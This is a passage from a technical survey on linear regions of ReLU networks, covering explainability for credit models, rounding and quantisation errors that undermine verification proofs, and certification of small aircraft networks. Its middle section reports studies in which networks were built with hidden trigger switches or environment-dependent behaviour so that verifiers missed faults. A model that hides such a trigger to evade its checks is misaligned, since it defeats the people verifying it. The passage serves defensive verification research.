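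Regions can be so small that each contains a single person. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on credit data from the scoring company FICO. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, and 98% of those regions held either a single record or only records with the same outcome. An exact explanation for one applicant would therefore apply to hardly anyone else in the data.

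### Merging regions and training for fewer

Merging regions that lead to the same decision can give broader explanations. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, do this without changing the function the network computes. They convert the network into a "typed affine decision structure", which is like a decision tree except that each test is an affine inequality, each endpoint can hold an affine function, and branches can share endpoints.

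For the seven-region network, the tests are x2 > x1 + 0.5, then x1 > 0, then x2 > 0, and finally whether the margin is positive. Two kinds of simplification shorten the tree:

- If the first two inequalities hold, x2 > 0 must hold too, so that test is unnecessary. (This is the activation pattern that never occurs.)
- If neither of the first two holds, the network never selects the first action, whatever the sign of x2. The remaining branches all end in the same decision, so they can merge.

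At (−0.1, −0.1), the explanation for the second action is now x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 and x1 ≤ 0. It covers two regions instead of one, uses one fewer inequality than the region's description, and is still exact.

The same structures can be used to subtract one network from another and find all the inputs where their outputs differ by more than a chosen amount, which would be useful after retraining. In *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), Schlüter uses decision trees compiled from networks to check fairness and robustness. But the structures can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and exact merging helps only where neighbouring regions agree.

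Sudjianto and colleagues merge regions more aggressively. Their toolkit, Aletheia, lists the regions that contain training data, groups neighbours with similar formulas, and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. For the FICO data, the merged models had fewer than two pieces on average, yet they predicted slightly better than the original networks, with an average AUC of 0.805 against 0.800. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random one who didn't.) Most of the 7,423 formulas evidently described quirks of the training process, and a single ordinary regression would have predicted as well.

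A home-lending network with only ten neurons had 62 regions, which the toolkit merged into three. AUC on new loans rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group contained 85% of the loans, where the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value mattered most. In a group where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. A loan officer could understand and question this explanation, but could hardly do so with 62 separate formulas of 55 features each.

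Merging can make predictions worse. On artificial data where a circle separates two classes, it reduced AUC from 0.917 to 0.872, because a few straight pieces fit a circle poorly. The merged model also differs from the original network, so its formulas no longer explain that network exactly. A bank can avoid this mismatch by using the merged model to make its decisions.

Another option is to train the network to have fewer regions. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) add a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. On the circle data, this left a little over ten regions where the output isn't constant, whereas an ordinary network in the 2020 study had 530 regions containing training data. On their own four-star scale, Sudjianto and Zhang give such networks four stars for explaining single predictions but two and a half for explaining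 the model as a whole.

Sudjianto and Zhang note that a 2021 handbook directs US bank examiners to assess whether banks consider explainability when they rate AI models. Banks also have to show that a model agrees with what they know about lending, such as that a lower credit score means a higher risk of default. With a linear formula, they can check this by looking at the sign of one coefficient in each region. The article *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models* reports that researchers at Wells Fargo began deploying such a technique, hoping to use more complex models for credit decisions. Most of Aletheia's functions are now also part of PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable models.

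### Are the inequalities causes?

Woods and colleagues call their explanations causal. This is reasonable in one sense, because the network's output depends only on its inputs. We can change an input, run the network again and see whether the action changes.

Breaking one of the inequalities does not always change the decision. At (0.4, 0.3), the explanation for the first action includes x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5. Raising x2 to 1 breaks this inequality, but the network still selects the first action, so calling the inequality a cause of the decision would be misleading.

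The test can also miss inputs that matter. At (1, 1), setting only one input to zero leaves the first action in place, so neither input seems necessary, but setting both to zero changes the action. The inequality x1 + x2 > 0.5 shows that either input can make up for the other.

Even a correct account of what changes the output may not describe causes in the world. A borrower who catches up on late payments changes both the payment status and, in time, the credit score, so a counterfactual that changes only one may describe a borrower who couldn't exist. In the home-lending model, one of the merged formulas gives a lower risk for loans made after the 2007 financial crisis. Sudjianto and colleagues attribute this to the stricter lending standards that followed, but that causal explanation comes from their knowledge of the mortgage market. The formula contains only a coefficient for the date,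 which would be the same if the crisis had changed who applied for loans instead of how banks approved them.

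## When the verified network and the running code differ

The formulas in these explanations and proofs treat weights, inputs and sums as real numbers. A processor can't store most real numbers exactly, so it rounds after each operation. The usual format for neural networks, 32-bit floating point, keeps 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits). The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof.

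Suppose a processor keeps only three significant decimal digits. At (0.0034, 0.497), the seven-region network has h2 and h3 on, and its exact margin is 0.0068 + 0.994 − 1 = 0.0008, so it should select the first action. The result now depends on the order of the sum:

- Adding from left to right gives 1.0008, which the processor rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.
- Starting with 0.994 − 1 gives −0.006, and adding 0.0068 gives 0.0008.

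A program that selects the first action only when the margin is positive gets this decision wrong if it adds from left to right.

The file that describes a network often doesn't specify the order of arithmetic operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, the exchange format used for the VNN-COMP benchmarks, doesn't specify it, so the same file can give different results on different machines.

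There is a limit to how wrong a sum can be. *TAO* (2025) derives the standard bound for adding n numbers one after another:

error ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one operation. With three decimal digits, u is 0.005 and the absolute values in the example add up to about 2, so the error is at most about 0.02. A margin of 0.0008 is far too small to be safe, but a margin above 0.02 would be positive in any order. With 32-bit numbers, the same bound is about 0.0000002.

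Rounding can also move a ReLU's input across zero, which wrongly switches the neuron on or off. This alone barely changes the neuron's output, because ReLU returns almost the same value just above and just below zero. But each layer passes its errors on to the next, where large weights can magnify them.

### Networks that passed verification and failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether floating-point errors could invalidate a proof. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to check that small changes to an image couldn't alter its label. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just approved it, then searched the approved range for an image that the running network labelled differently. With 64 images and five ways of running the same networks, they found one in 82 of the 320 cases. The least accurate of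 the five, a fast algorithm for image networks, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, approved 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds accidentally provided a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still get wrong results from CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed a network to mislead the verifier. They hid a switch in a digit classifier and made it activate when the image contains a small mark. MIPVerify missed the switch because of rounding. It reported that an allowed change could cause an error for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%.

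Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the accuracy unchanged and either disabled the switch or made it visible to the verifier, which then detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. They expected other attacks to get around this defence.

Even verifiers that carefully track rounding in their own calculations can be wrong about the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that they correctly bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes something else. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another, depending on the numerical precision or the order of addition. These networks misled every verifier the team tested.

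*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. So the proofs from the best verifier for the aircraft properties don't strictly apply to the code that would run on an aircraft.

### Margins that cover rounding error

Murray also measured how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The tests used a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. The verifier computes a number L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It approves an input for all changes up to size ε if

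margin > Lε.

Murray found false approvals for all three image classifiers tested, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the usual sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found none.

The result was different when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger. In real arithmetic the digit classifier was practically unchanged, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Of the 9,549 test images that the verifier still approved, at least 24 had a nearby image that the classifier labelled differently. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of approvals were false.

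Rounding is therefore a serious concern for anyone who has to approve a network from a supplier they don't trust, but developers who trained the network themselves have little reason to worry about it. Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP into C code and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 false properties, which suggests that rounding rarely matters in ordinary networks.

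To cover both cases, Murray adds a bound on the rounding error to the right-hand side of the inequality. The bound must hold for every input within ε, because rounding affects the neighbouring inputs too. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the verifier approves. For the last column, Murray tightened the bound by running the network at higher precision before deployment.

| Test set | Real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With tightened bound |
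|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Accounting for rounding reduces verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the changes the verifier has to cover. DeepPoly can also account for rounding, but it loses more verified accuracy. Even a version that undercounts the errors kept only 1.3% to 70% of its verified accuracy on four of five image datasets, and nearly all of it on the fifth, MNIST.

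Murray's guarantee assumes that the processor rounds every operation in the standard way, but some specialised chips don't. With 64-bit numbers, the rounding bound doesn't reduce the number of inputs the method approves, but with 16-bit numbers the bound is so large that the method approves none.

The same idea works for a list of regions. One can check that the margin at every corner exceeds a rounding bound that holds for the whole set of inputs, rather than just checking that it is positive.

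### What quantisation does to the regions

Many embedded chips have little memory and work fastest with small integers. Quantisation adapts a network to these chips by replacing each weight w with an integer q, where w ≈ sq for a fixed step size s. With 8 bits, q can range from −128 to 127. Using 8-bit weights would shrink the 45 aircraft networks from 2.4 megabytes to 0.6.

Rounding the weights and biases moves the boundaries between regions and can remove a region. For example, we can round the seven-region network with a step size of 1, which is much coarser than usual. All its constants are whole numbers except the −0.5 in h1 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − 0.5). If we round that to 0, the first neuron's switching line moves from x2 = x1 + 0.5 to x2 = x1. All three lines now pass through the origin, so the triangle in the middle disappears and six regions remain. At (−0.1, 0.35), which was in the triangle,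 the margin changes from −0.3 to 0.15 and the network selects the other action.

The chip also rounds the neurons' outputs, which breaks up the regions themselves. Consider a network that computes 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x). In real arithmetic this is zero for every x from 0 to 1, and the whole interval is a single region. Now suppose the chip stores each neuron's output as a whole number:

| x | ReLU(x), rounded | ReLU(2x), rounded | Result |
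|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The result is correct at both endpoints of the interval but wrong in between. Because the function is now a step function, checking the endpoints no longer proves anything about the points between them.

Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits into the available bits, so the numbers can be added in any order without changing the sum. A verifier can then use exactly the same arithmetic as the chip, which is why Jia and Rinard suggested quantisation as a remedy.

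### Proofs for quantised networks

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verifying a quantised network is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks, if the weights are already quantised and the property consists of linear inequalities. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had shown that the problem can be PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is worse than NP-complete, and many readers wrongly concluded that quantisation makes verification harder in principle. The 2020 result relies on a richer language for properties, which can refer to individual bits.

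In practice, though, the integer problem can be harder. Once we fix the activation pattern of a real-valued network, we can quickly solve the remaining problem with a linear program. If the variables have to be integers, the corresponding problem is NP-complete even with the pattern fixed, so a single region can be difficult.

Verification is still possible for at least some quantised networks of the size used in aircraft. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) reports testing quantised versions of all 45 aircraft networks on ten properties, including versions of property 3 that each require a particular turn. The tests proved that the network satisfies the property in 55 of the 450 cases. In many of the other cases the property must be false, since a network can't recommend two different turns for the same input.

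A proof about the original network can also apply to the quantised one if their outputs are close enough. In the seven-region example, changing −0.5 to 0 raises h1 by at most 0.5 and never lowers it. The margin therefore rises by at most 0.5, so every input with an original margin above 0 or below −0.5 keeps its action. The earlier proof that the network selects the first action on the square from 0.3 to 1 still holds.

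*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the error that quantisation introduces. Bounding this error lets engineers reuse an existing proof, but the method fails wherever the original margin is smaller than the bound. Murray notes that several tools for comparing a network with its quantised version assume real arithmetic for both, so they leave out rounding while the network runs.

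If a network has few inputs, one can instead round them so that only a finite number of cases remain, then test every case. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) does this for the aircraft networks. The network only receives rounded inputs, so these tests show whether the property holds for every real input. If the tests use the same code and hardware as the aircraft, they also account for every rounding error in the network's arithmetic.

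With 100 values for each of five inputs, the list of all input combinations has 10 billion entries. Each entry takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a computer that performs 100 billion multiplications per second would need about 22 minutes per network. With ten inputs, it would need hundreds of thousands of years.

Rounding the inputs makes the advisories slightly coarser, because all inputs that round to the same point get the same advisory. Bak and Tran used the same idea to analyse whole encounters between aircraft. They point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so the method works for networks of any size with any type of layer.

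### Checking the code and its timing

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. Ordinary software verifiers can already analyse the exact behaviour of C code, including its rounding, so they can find faults that don't exist in real arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1). For real numbers it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input.

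Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

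The software verifiers succeeded mostly on single layers and functions. On average, they solved 42% of the programs that contain one layer, but only 3% of those with control networks from VNN-COMP. In an earlier study, however, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), a code-level method was faster than the verifier Marabou and solved more cases on property 1 of the aircraft networks. Even so, software verifiers are currently more useful for checking parts of a network's code than for proving a property of the whole network.

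An embedded program also has to finish on time, since a correct aircraft advisory is of little use if it arrives late. ACETONE generates plain C code from a trained network, and a separate tool can calculate that code's longest possible running time. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) adapts ACETONE to processors with several cores, which also requires planning how the cores share the work.

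Small ReLU networks suit this kind of analysis because they perform almost the same operations for every input. Plain generated code also fixes the order of the additions, so a rounding analysis can examine the sums that the chip will compute. The code probably runs somewhat slower, since it can't switch to the fastest algorithm for a given machine. The time limit holds only for the processor that the engineers analysed, so they have to repeat the analysis if they change the hardware.

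## Certifying small neural networks for aircraft

A neural network can't be used in flight until an aviation authority accepts that it is safe, even if its code matches its proof and runs on time. For collision avoidance, the simplest safety argument is that the network gives the same advice as a table the authorities already accept. No trained network matches the table everywhere, so the aircraft also needs a way to correct the network's advice where the two differ.

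### Storing the network's mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* builds such corrections for two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. A safety net for either system works like this:

1. Before the flight, run each network at every point on the table's grid and compare its advisory with the table's.
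2. Wherever the two differ, store the grid point and the table's advisory.
3. In flight, round the measured inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the stored list, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Distance, direction, relative heading | Relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, time to closest approach |
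| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The safety net therefore uses a complete list of known mistakes, rather than estimating the network's error in flight or acting only when that error passes a limit. A badly trained network needs a longer list than a good one, but it is just as safe on the grid.

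Engineers can use the Advisory Viewer, a tool from *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024), to see where the mistakes are. It maps the networks' decisions as any two inputs vary and redraws the map immediately when someone changes another input. The maps resemble those of Sotoudeh and Thakur. They help people find and understand faults, but the guarantee comes from testing every grid point, which doesn't involve linear regions.

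On a desktop processor, an advisory takes about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and the system needs only one update per second. The memory savings are less convincing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares the safety nets with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, which makes the HCAS net about 860 times smaller and the VCAS net 18 times smaller. But the HCAS and VCAS tables are themselves far smaller, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net in each case. Tighter storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories, so the plain list could be cut to about 17 MiB.

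A network could save memory on the real system, where the table is much larger. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. To cover the full ranges, each network would need to handle about 1.2 billion grid points. A plain list for 40 networks would take 48 GB. If the networks were still right at 99.65% of the points, corrections for the rest would take about 3.5 GB, at 21 bytes each. But a current flight computer may have only 512 MB of memory, so the networks would have to be more accurate or the corrections more compact.

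The approach has two other limits. It needs a complete table of right answers, which rules out most uses of neural networks. Like the decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues proposed, it also returns only an advisory, without scores. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that ACAS X weights several possible states instead of relying on a single estimate of where the intruder is. Combining the advice for those states normally requires the scores.

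### Checking boxes instead of points

Rounding to the nearest grid point can make the advice change abruptly. In HCAS, grid points are 9 degrees apart in direction and, at the largest distances, 8,000 feet apart. Interpolating the scores between grid points, as is done with the original tables, avoids this problem.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included Airbus engineers, describes an earlier safety net that covers the space between the grid points. The method divides the inputs into boxes with grid points at their corners. Within a box, the network may give any advisory that the table gives at one of the corners. If a verifier can't prove that the network follows this rule, the aircraft uses the table's entries for that box.

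The seven-region network shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a table has grid points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for each input, and gives the second action at (0, 0) and the first action at the other eight points. The network is wrong at (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), where its margin is −0.2, so the first design stores those two points.

The second design checks the four squares between the points. In the lower left square, both actions occur at the corners, so either is acceptable. In the other three, only the first action is acceptable. The network breaks this rule in the two squares next to the lower left one, so the safety net replaces the network there.

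The first design rounds the input (0.3, 0.05) to (0.4, 0), finds that point on its list and selects the first action. The second design runs the network, which has a margin of −0.3 and selects the second action. Each design is correct by its own definition, because the table doesn't specify which action to select between its points.

In the aircraft tables, 87% of the boxes allow only one advisory, so this freedom matters mainly along the boundaries between advisories. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly on all the boxes, which took about 15 minutes per design. They then ran Reluplex and another complete verifier on the boxes that DeepPoly couldn't settle, which took 48 to 63 hours. The networks matched the table in about 95% of cases, and the stored part of the table took up at most 162 kilobytes.

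To make this feasible, they fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions, compared with almost 37 billion in the full five-dimensional problem. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, but this argument isn't a proof for other speeds.

Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties from *Reluplex* insufficient for certification because those properties have no explicit link to the aviation standard. The table is part of the standard, so an authority can recognise agreement with it as a requirement. Their full safety argument has 120 elements. One part compares whole simulated encounters under the networks and under the table, in case checking individual states misses a problem.

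Later work has focused on this argument. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into reusable patterns based on the draft of a new industry standard. Pagetti (2023) still presented the safety net as a backup for places where the networks don't reproduce the table well. A programme from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, lists further talks on exactly implementing ACAS Xu under the new standard and on formally verifying an embedded version.

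### Estimating braking distance

A runway overrun warning tells pilots to go around if the aircraft won't be able to stop on the runway. A network can estimate the braking distance with less computing power than the original calculation. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban shows how to verify such a network, using a toy version with 12 hidden neurons. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope, each scaled from −1 to 1.

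Suppose the runway length is 2,500 and we want to prove that the estimated braking distance is always shorter. Bounding each neuron separately gives a distance of up to 5,586. This is a false alarm, because the two neurons that raise the estimate never reach their maximums together. The network's longest estimate is about 1,864, at a corner of the input box.

Urban also checks "hypersafety" properties, which compare the network's decisions for different inputs. For example, two landings should get the same decision if they differ only in an input that isn't supposed to matter. To check this, the program divides the input space into smaller boxes and looks for a decision that depends on that input. With fairly small boxes, DeepPoly could analyse the whole input space in under 3 seconds. Bounding each neuron separately covered at most 84% of it and took up to 65 seconds.

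Urban also uses the same tools to explain a decision by looking for a small set of inputs whose values guarantee it, whatever the other inputs are. This replaces listing a region's inequalities. In one example with a runway length of 1,864, the lowest altitude alone guarantees that the network recommends landing. Among the looser methods, DeepPoly needs altitude plus either speed or slope, and bounding each neuron separately needs all three. The altitude-only explanation would make sense to a pilot, but it is short partly because the runway is almost exactly as long as the longest estimate, so the network recommends landing for nearly every input.

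Unlike the collision avoidance networks, a braking network replaces a continuous calculation rather than a finite table, so engineers have to prove something about its behavior between grid points. Methods based on sets and regions are therefore more useful here than testing individual points. The toy network shows that such proofs are possible with six inputs, but not how long they would take for a network accurate enough to use on an aircraft.

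### Requirements that no line of code carries out

Conventional certification starts with the functions an aircraft must perform. Engineers work out how serious a failure of each function would be and set how likely that failure is allowed to be. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). The standard DO-178C then sets rules for developing the software, which are strictest for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic.

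Under these rules, engineers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, write code to meet them and test the code against them. An inspector can trace any requirement to the code that implements it, or check why any line of code is there. Levy and Perl report that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been caused by a failure in software developed this way.

A trained network breaks this chain. Suppose the seven-region network must select the first action everywhere on the square from 0.3 to 1. A programmer could write a line of ordinary code that does this, but in the network the result depends on several weights together, and each of them also affects decisions outside the square. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, describe the general problem as a low-level design that people can't trace directly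 to functional needs.

A list of regions partly makes up for this. The requirement about the square involves only two regions, and the formulas in those regions show why it holds. An inspector could therefore trace the requirement to two pieces of the function, though not to particular weights. But retraining the network to satisfy another requirement can change both pieces, and engineers would then have to repeat the proof.

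### Where the rules stand

Europe is still preparing its first binding rules. On 10 November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and wants a general framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. The consultation lasted three months. A second proposal, which Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* listed for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas. EASA lists rules on air taxis, aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those that could change.

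EASA's concept papers give more technical detail. The edition from 2024 adds steps for preparing data, training a model and verifying the result to the usual development process. It asks developers to do the following:

- Put a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on its training data.
- Verify the trained network against its requirements, then do the same for the version that runs on the aircraft.
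- Show that the network's behaviour is stable over its whole operating range, including unusual cases.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that statistical testing alone can't meet these demands, which leaves a role for formal methods. EASA accepts that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. The 2024 paper also calls for explanations for the people who develop and investigate a system and for those who use it in flight.

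EASA proposed a new edition in June 2026, which was still open for comment when the paper on safety nets came out in August. The proposal would cover AI in general instead of only machine learning. It would also require two performance limits instead of one, the first from theory before testing and the second from evidence afterwards. The researchers think a safety net can meet the second requirement, because testing every grid point shows that no errors remain on the grid, but can't easily meet the first. EASA hasn't ruled on this.

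The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. It applies only to the part of a system that contains machine learning, and existing standards still cover the ordinary software around it. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE planned supporting documents for June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* explains that although such standards aren't law, once authorities recognise one, a manufacturer can get a system certified by showing that it complies.

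The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Its report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers a system at DAL A, the strictest level. The report uses "Overarching Properties", an approach that replaces detailed rules about the development process with three broad claims: the stated behaviour is what people want, the system behaves as stated, and anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Developers can use formal proofs as evidence for these claims. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares the FAA's approach with EASA's and suggests either aligning the two or finding practical ways for them to coexist.

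### What a geometric proof can contribute

Geometric analysis helps most with the second of those three claims, that the system behaves as stated. If a network has a few measured inputs and a written specification, an exact list of regions or a bounding proof can show that the network meets the specification for every input in a box. The list of regions also helps with the third claim, because it can reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, like the weak left turns behind the aircraft on the advisory maps.

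Proving that a network matches its collision avoidance table doesn't prove that the table is safe. The table comes from a model of how aircraft fly and how pilots respond, and if that model is wrong, a network that matches the table perfectly repeats the mistake. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) followed whole encounters for networks like those in HCAS and VCAS. The networks were provably safe as long as both aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe. Choosing the right bounds requires evidence about real aircraft and pilots.

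The inputs raise a similar problem. Katz and colleagues note that transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and that errors in the measured direction to an intruder tend to persist from one measurement to the next. A proof can allow for such errors by covering a box around each measured state. But the size of the box has to come from tests of the sensors, because the proof can't show whether the box is large enough.

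Training data are less of a concern for the collision avoidance networks, because these networks are trained on the table itself. A braking network is trained on calculations or measurements. If these leave out wet runways, the network may agree with its reference everywhere and still be dangerously wrong on them.

These limits favour small networks with narrow tasks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will start with narrowly defined uses that engineers can verify thoroughly. A camera-based landing system is much harder to verify this way, because nobody can write down inequalities that describe every image of a runway.

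### Statistical evidence and runtime monitors

Levy and Perl propose measuring how often a network fails instead. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A program called RoMA then changes an input at random many times, each time recording the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how likely a wrong answer is to score above a chosen threshold.

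RoMA needs no access to the weights and works on networks far too large for exact methods. On the small aircraft networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact failure rates and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact count.

For failures as rare as one in a billion, though, the result depends on whether the normal distribution is still accurate far beyond nearly all of the samples. A narrow band of wrong advice, like those sampling missed on the aircraft maps, might not follow that distribution.

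Plain sampling avoids that assumption but needs more runs. If a network passes n independent random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes 3 billion tests, or about 17 hours for a network as fast as those in HCAS. Choosing the tests is harder, because the result holds only if they occur in the same proportions as real encounters, and nobody knows those proportions well enough to rule out a one-in-a-billion event. A proof that covers every input doesn't depend on those proportions. But if a property is false in some small area, judging the risk requires a statistical estimate of how often aircraft enter that area.

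Other engineers prefer to rely on the network as little as possible. A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during the flight and hands control to a simpler system when it detects a problem. NASA (2024) describes how a safety argument can then rest on the system's architecture, so that only certain components need the stricter levels of assurance. If the monitor and the backup are ordinary software, engineers can certify them in the usual way. A monitor can also respond to a failed sensor, whereas a proof about the network takes the inputs as given.

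But a monitor needs a rule for when to step in. Suppose a monitor for the braking network calculates a cautious distance with a simple formula and orders a go-around whenever that distance is longer than the runway. If the formula is too cautious, pilots will abandon many safe landings, and if it isn't cautious enough, the monitor will miss unsafe ones. With a list of the network's regions, engineers could find every combination of weight, speed, wind and the other inputs where the monitor would overrule the network, and adjust the rule before the aircraft flies.

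## Two-dimensional slices of image classifiers

The braking network has six inputs, but a classifier for MNIST digits has 784, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image. No program can list all the regions of such a network, but a program can still compute the network's output exactly across a plane. The resulting picture depends on the choice of plane.

### A plane through three images

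Researchers often choose a plane that passes through three real images. Write x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the images, each as a list of 784 numbers. Every point on the plane is then a mixture of the three:

w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 1.

To draw the plane so that distances on the drawing equal distances between images, we need two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first, u, points from x₀ to x₁. We get the second, v, by subtracting from x₂ − x₀ the part along u and scaling the rest to length 1. The point (a, b) on the drawing represents the image x₀ + au + bv.

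Only three points on this plane are sure to be natural images. Inside the triangle they form, all three weights are positive, and the mixture looks like three digits printed on top of each other. Outside the triangle, at least one weight is negative, so at least one digit appears as a photographic negative. Pixel values can also fall outside the valid range. For example, a pixel that is 1 in x₀ and 0 in the other two images has the value 1.5 wherever w₀ is 1.5.

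The plane also excludes most natural variations of the three images. For example, a digit shifted one pixel to the left is still a valid digit, but it is almost never a mixture of the original three images.

### How SplineCam finds the polygons

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, describe a program that computes all the linear regions on such a plane. It starts with a polygon, usually a square, and works through the network one layer at a time:

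1. Turn each first-layer neuron's boundary into a line. A neuron with weights w and bias c switches where w·x + c = 0. Substituting x = x₀ + au + bv gives (w·u)a + (w·v)b + (w·x₀ + c) = 0, which is the equation of a line on the drawing.
2. Find all the points where these lines cross each other or the edge of the polygon. Sort the points along each line and join neighbouring ones, which gives a graph of points and edges.
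3. Read off the regions. Start with an edge on the outside and find the shortest way back from one end to the other without using that edge. The resulting loop surrounds one region. Then follow each newly found inner edge in the opposite direction to find the region on its other side.
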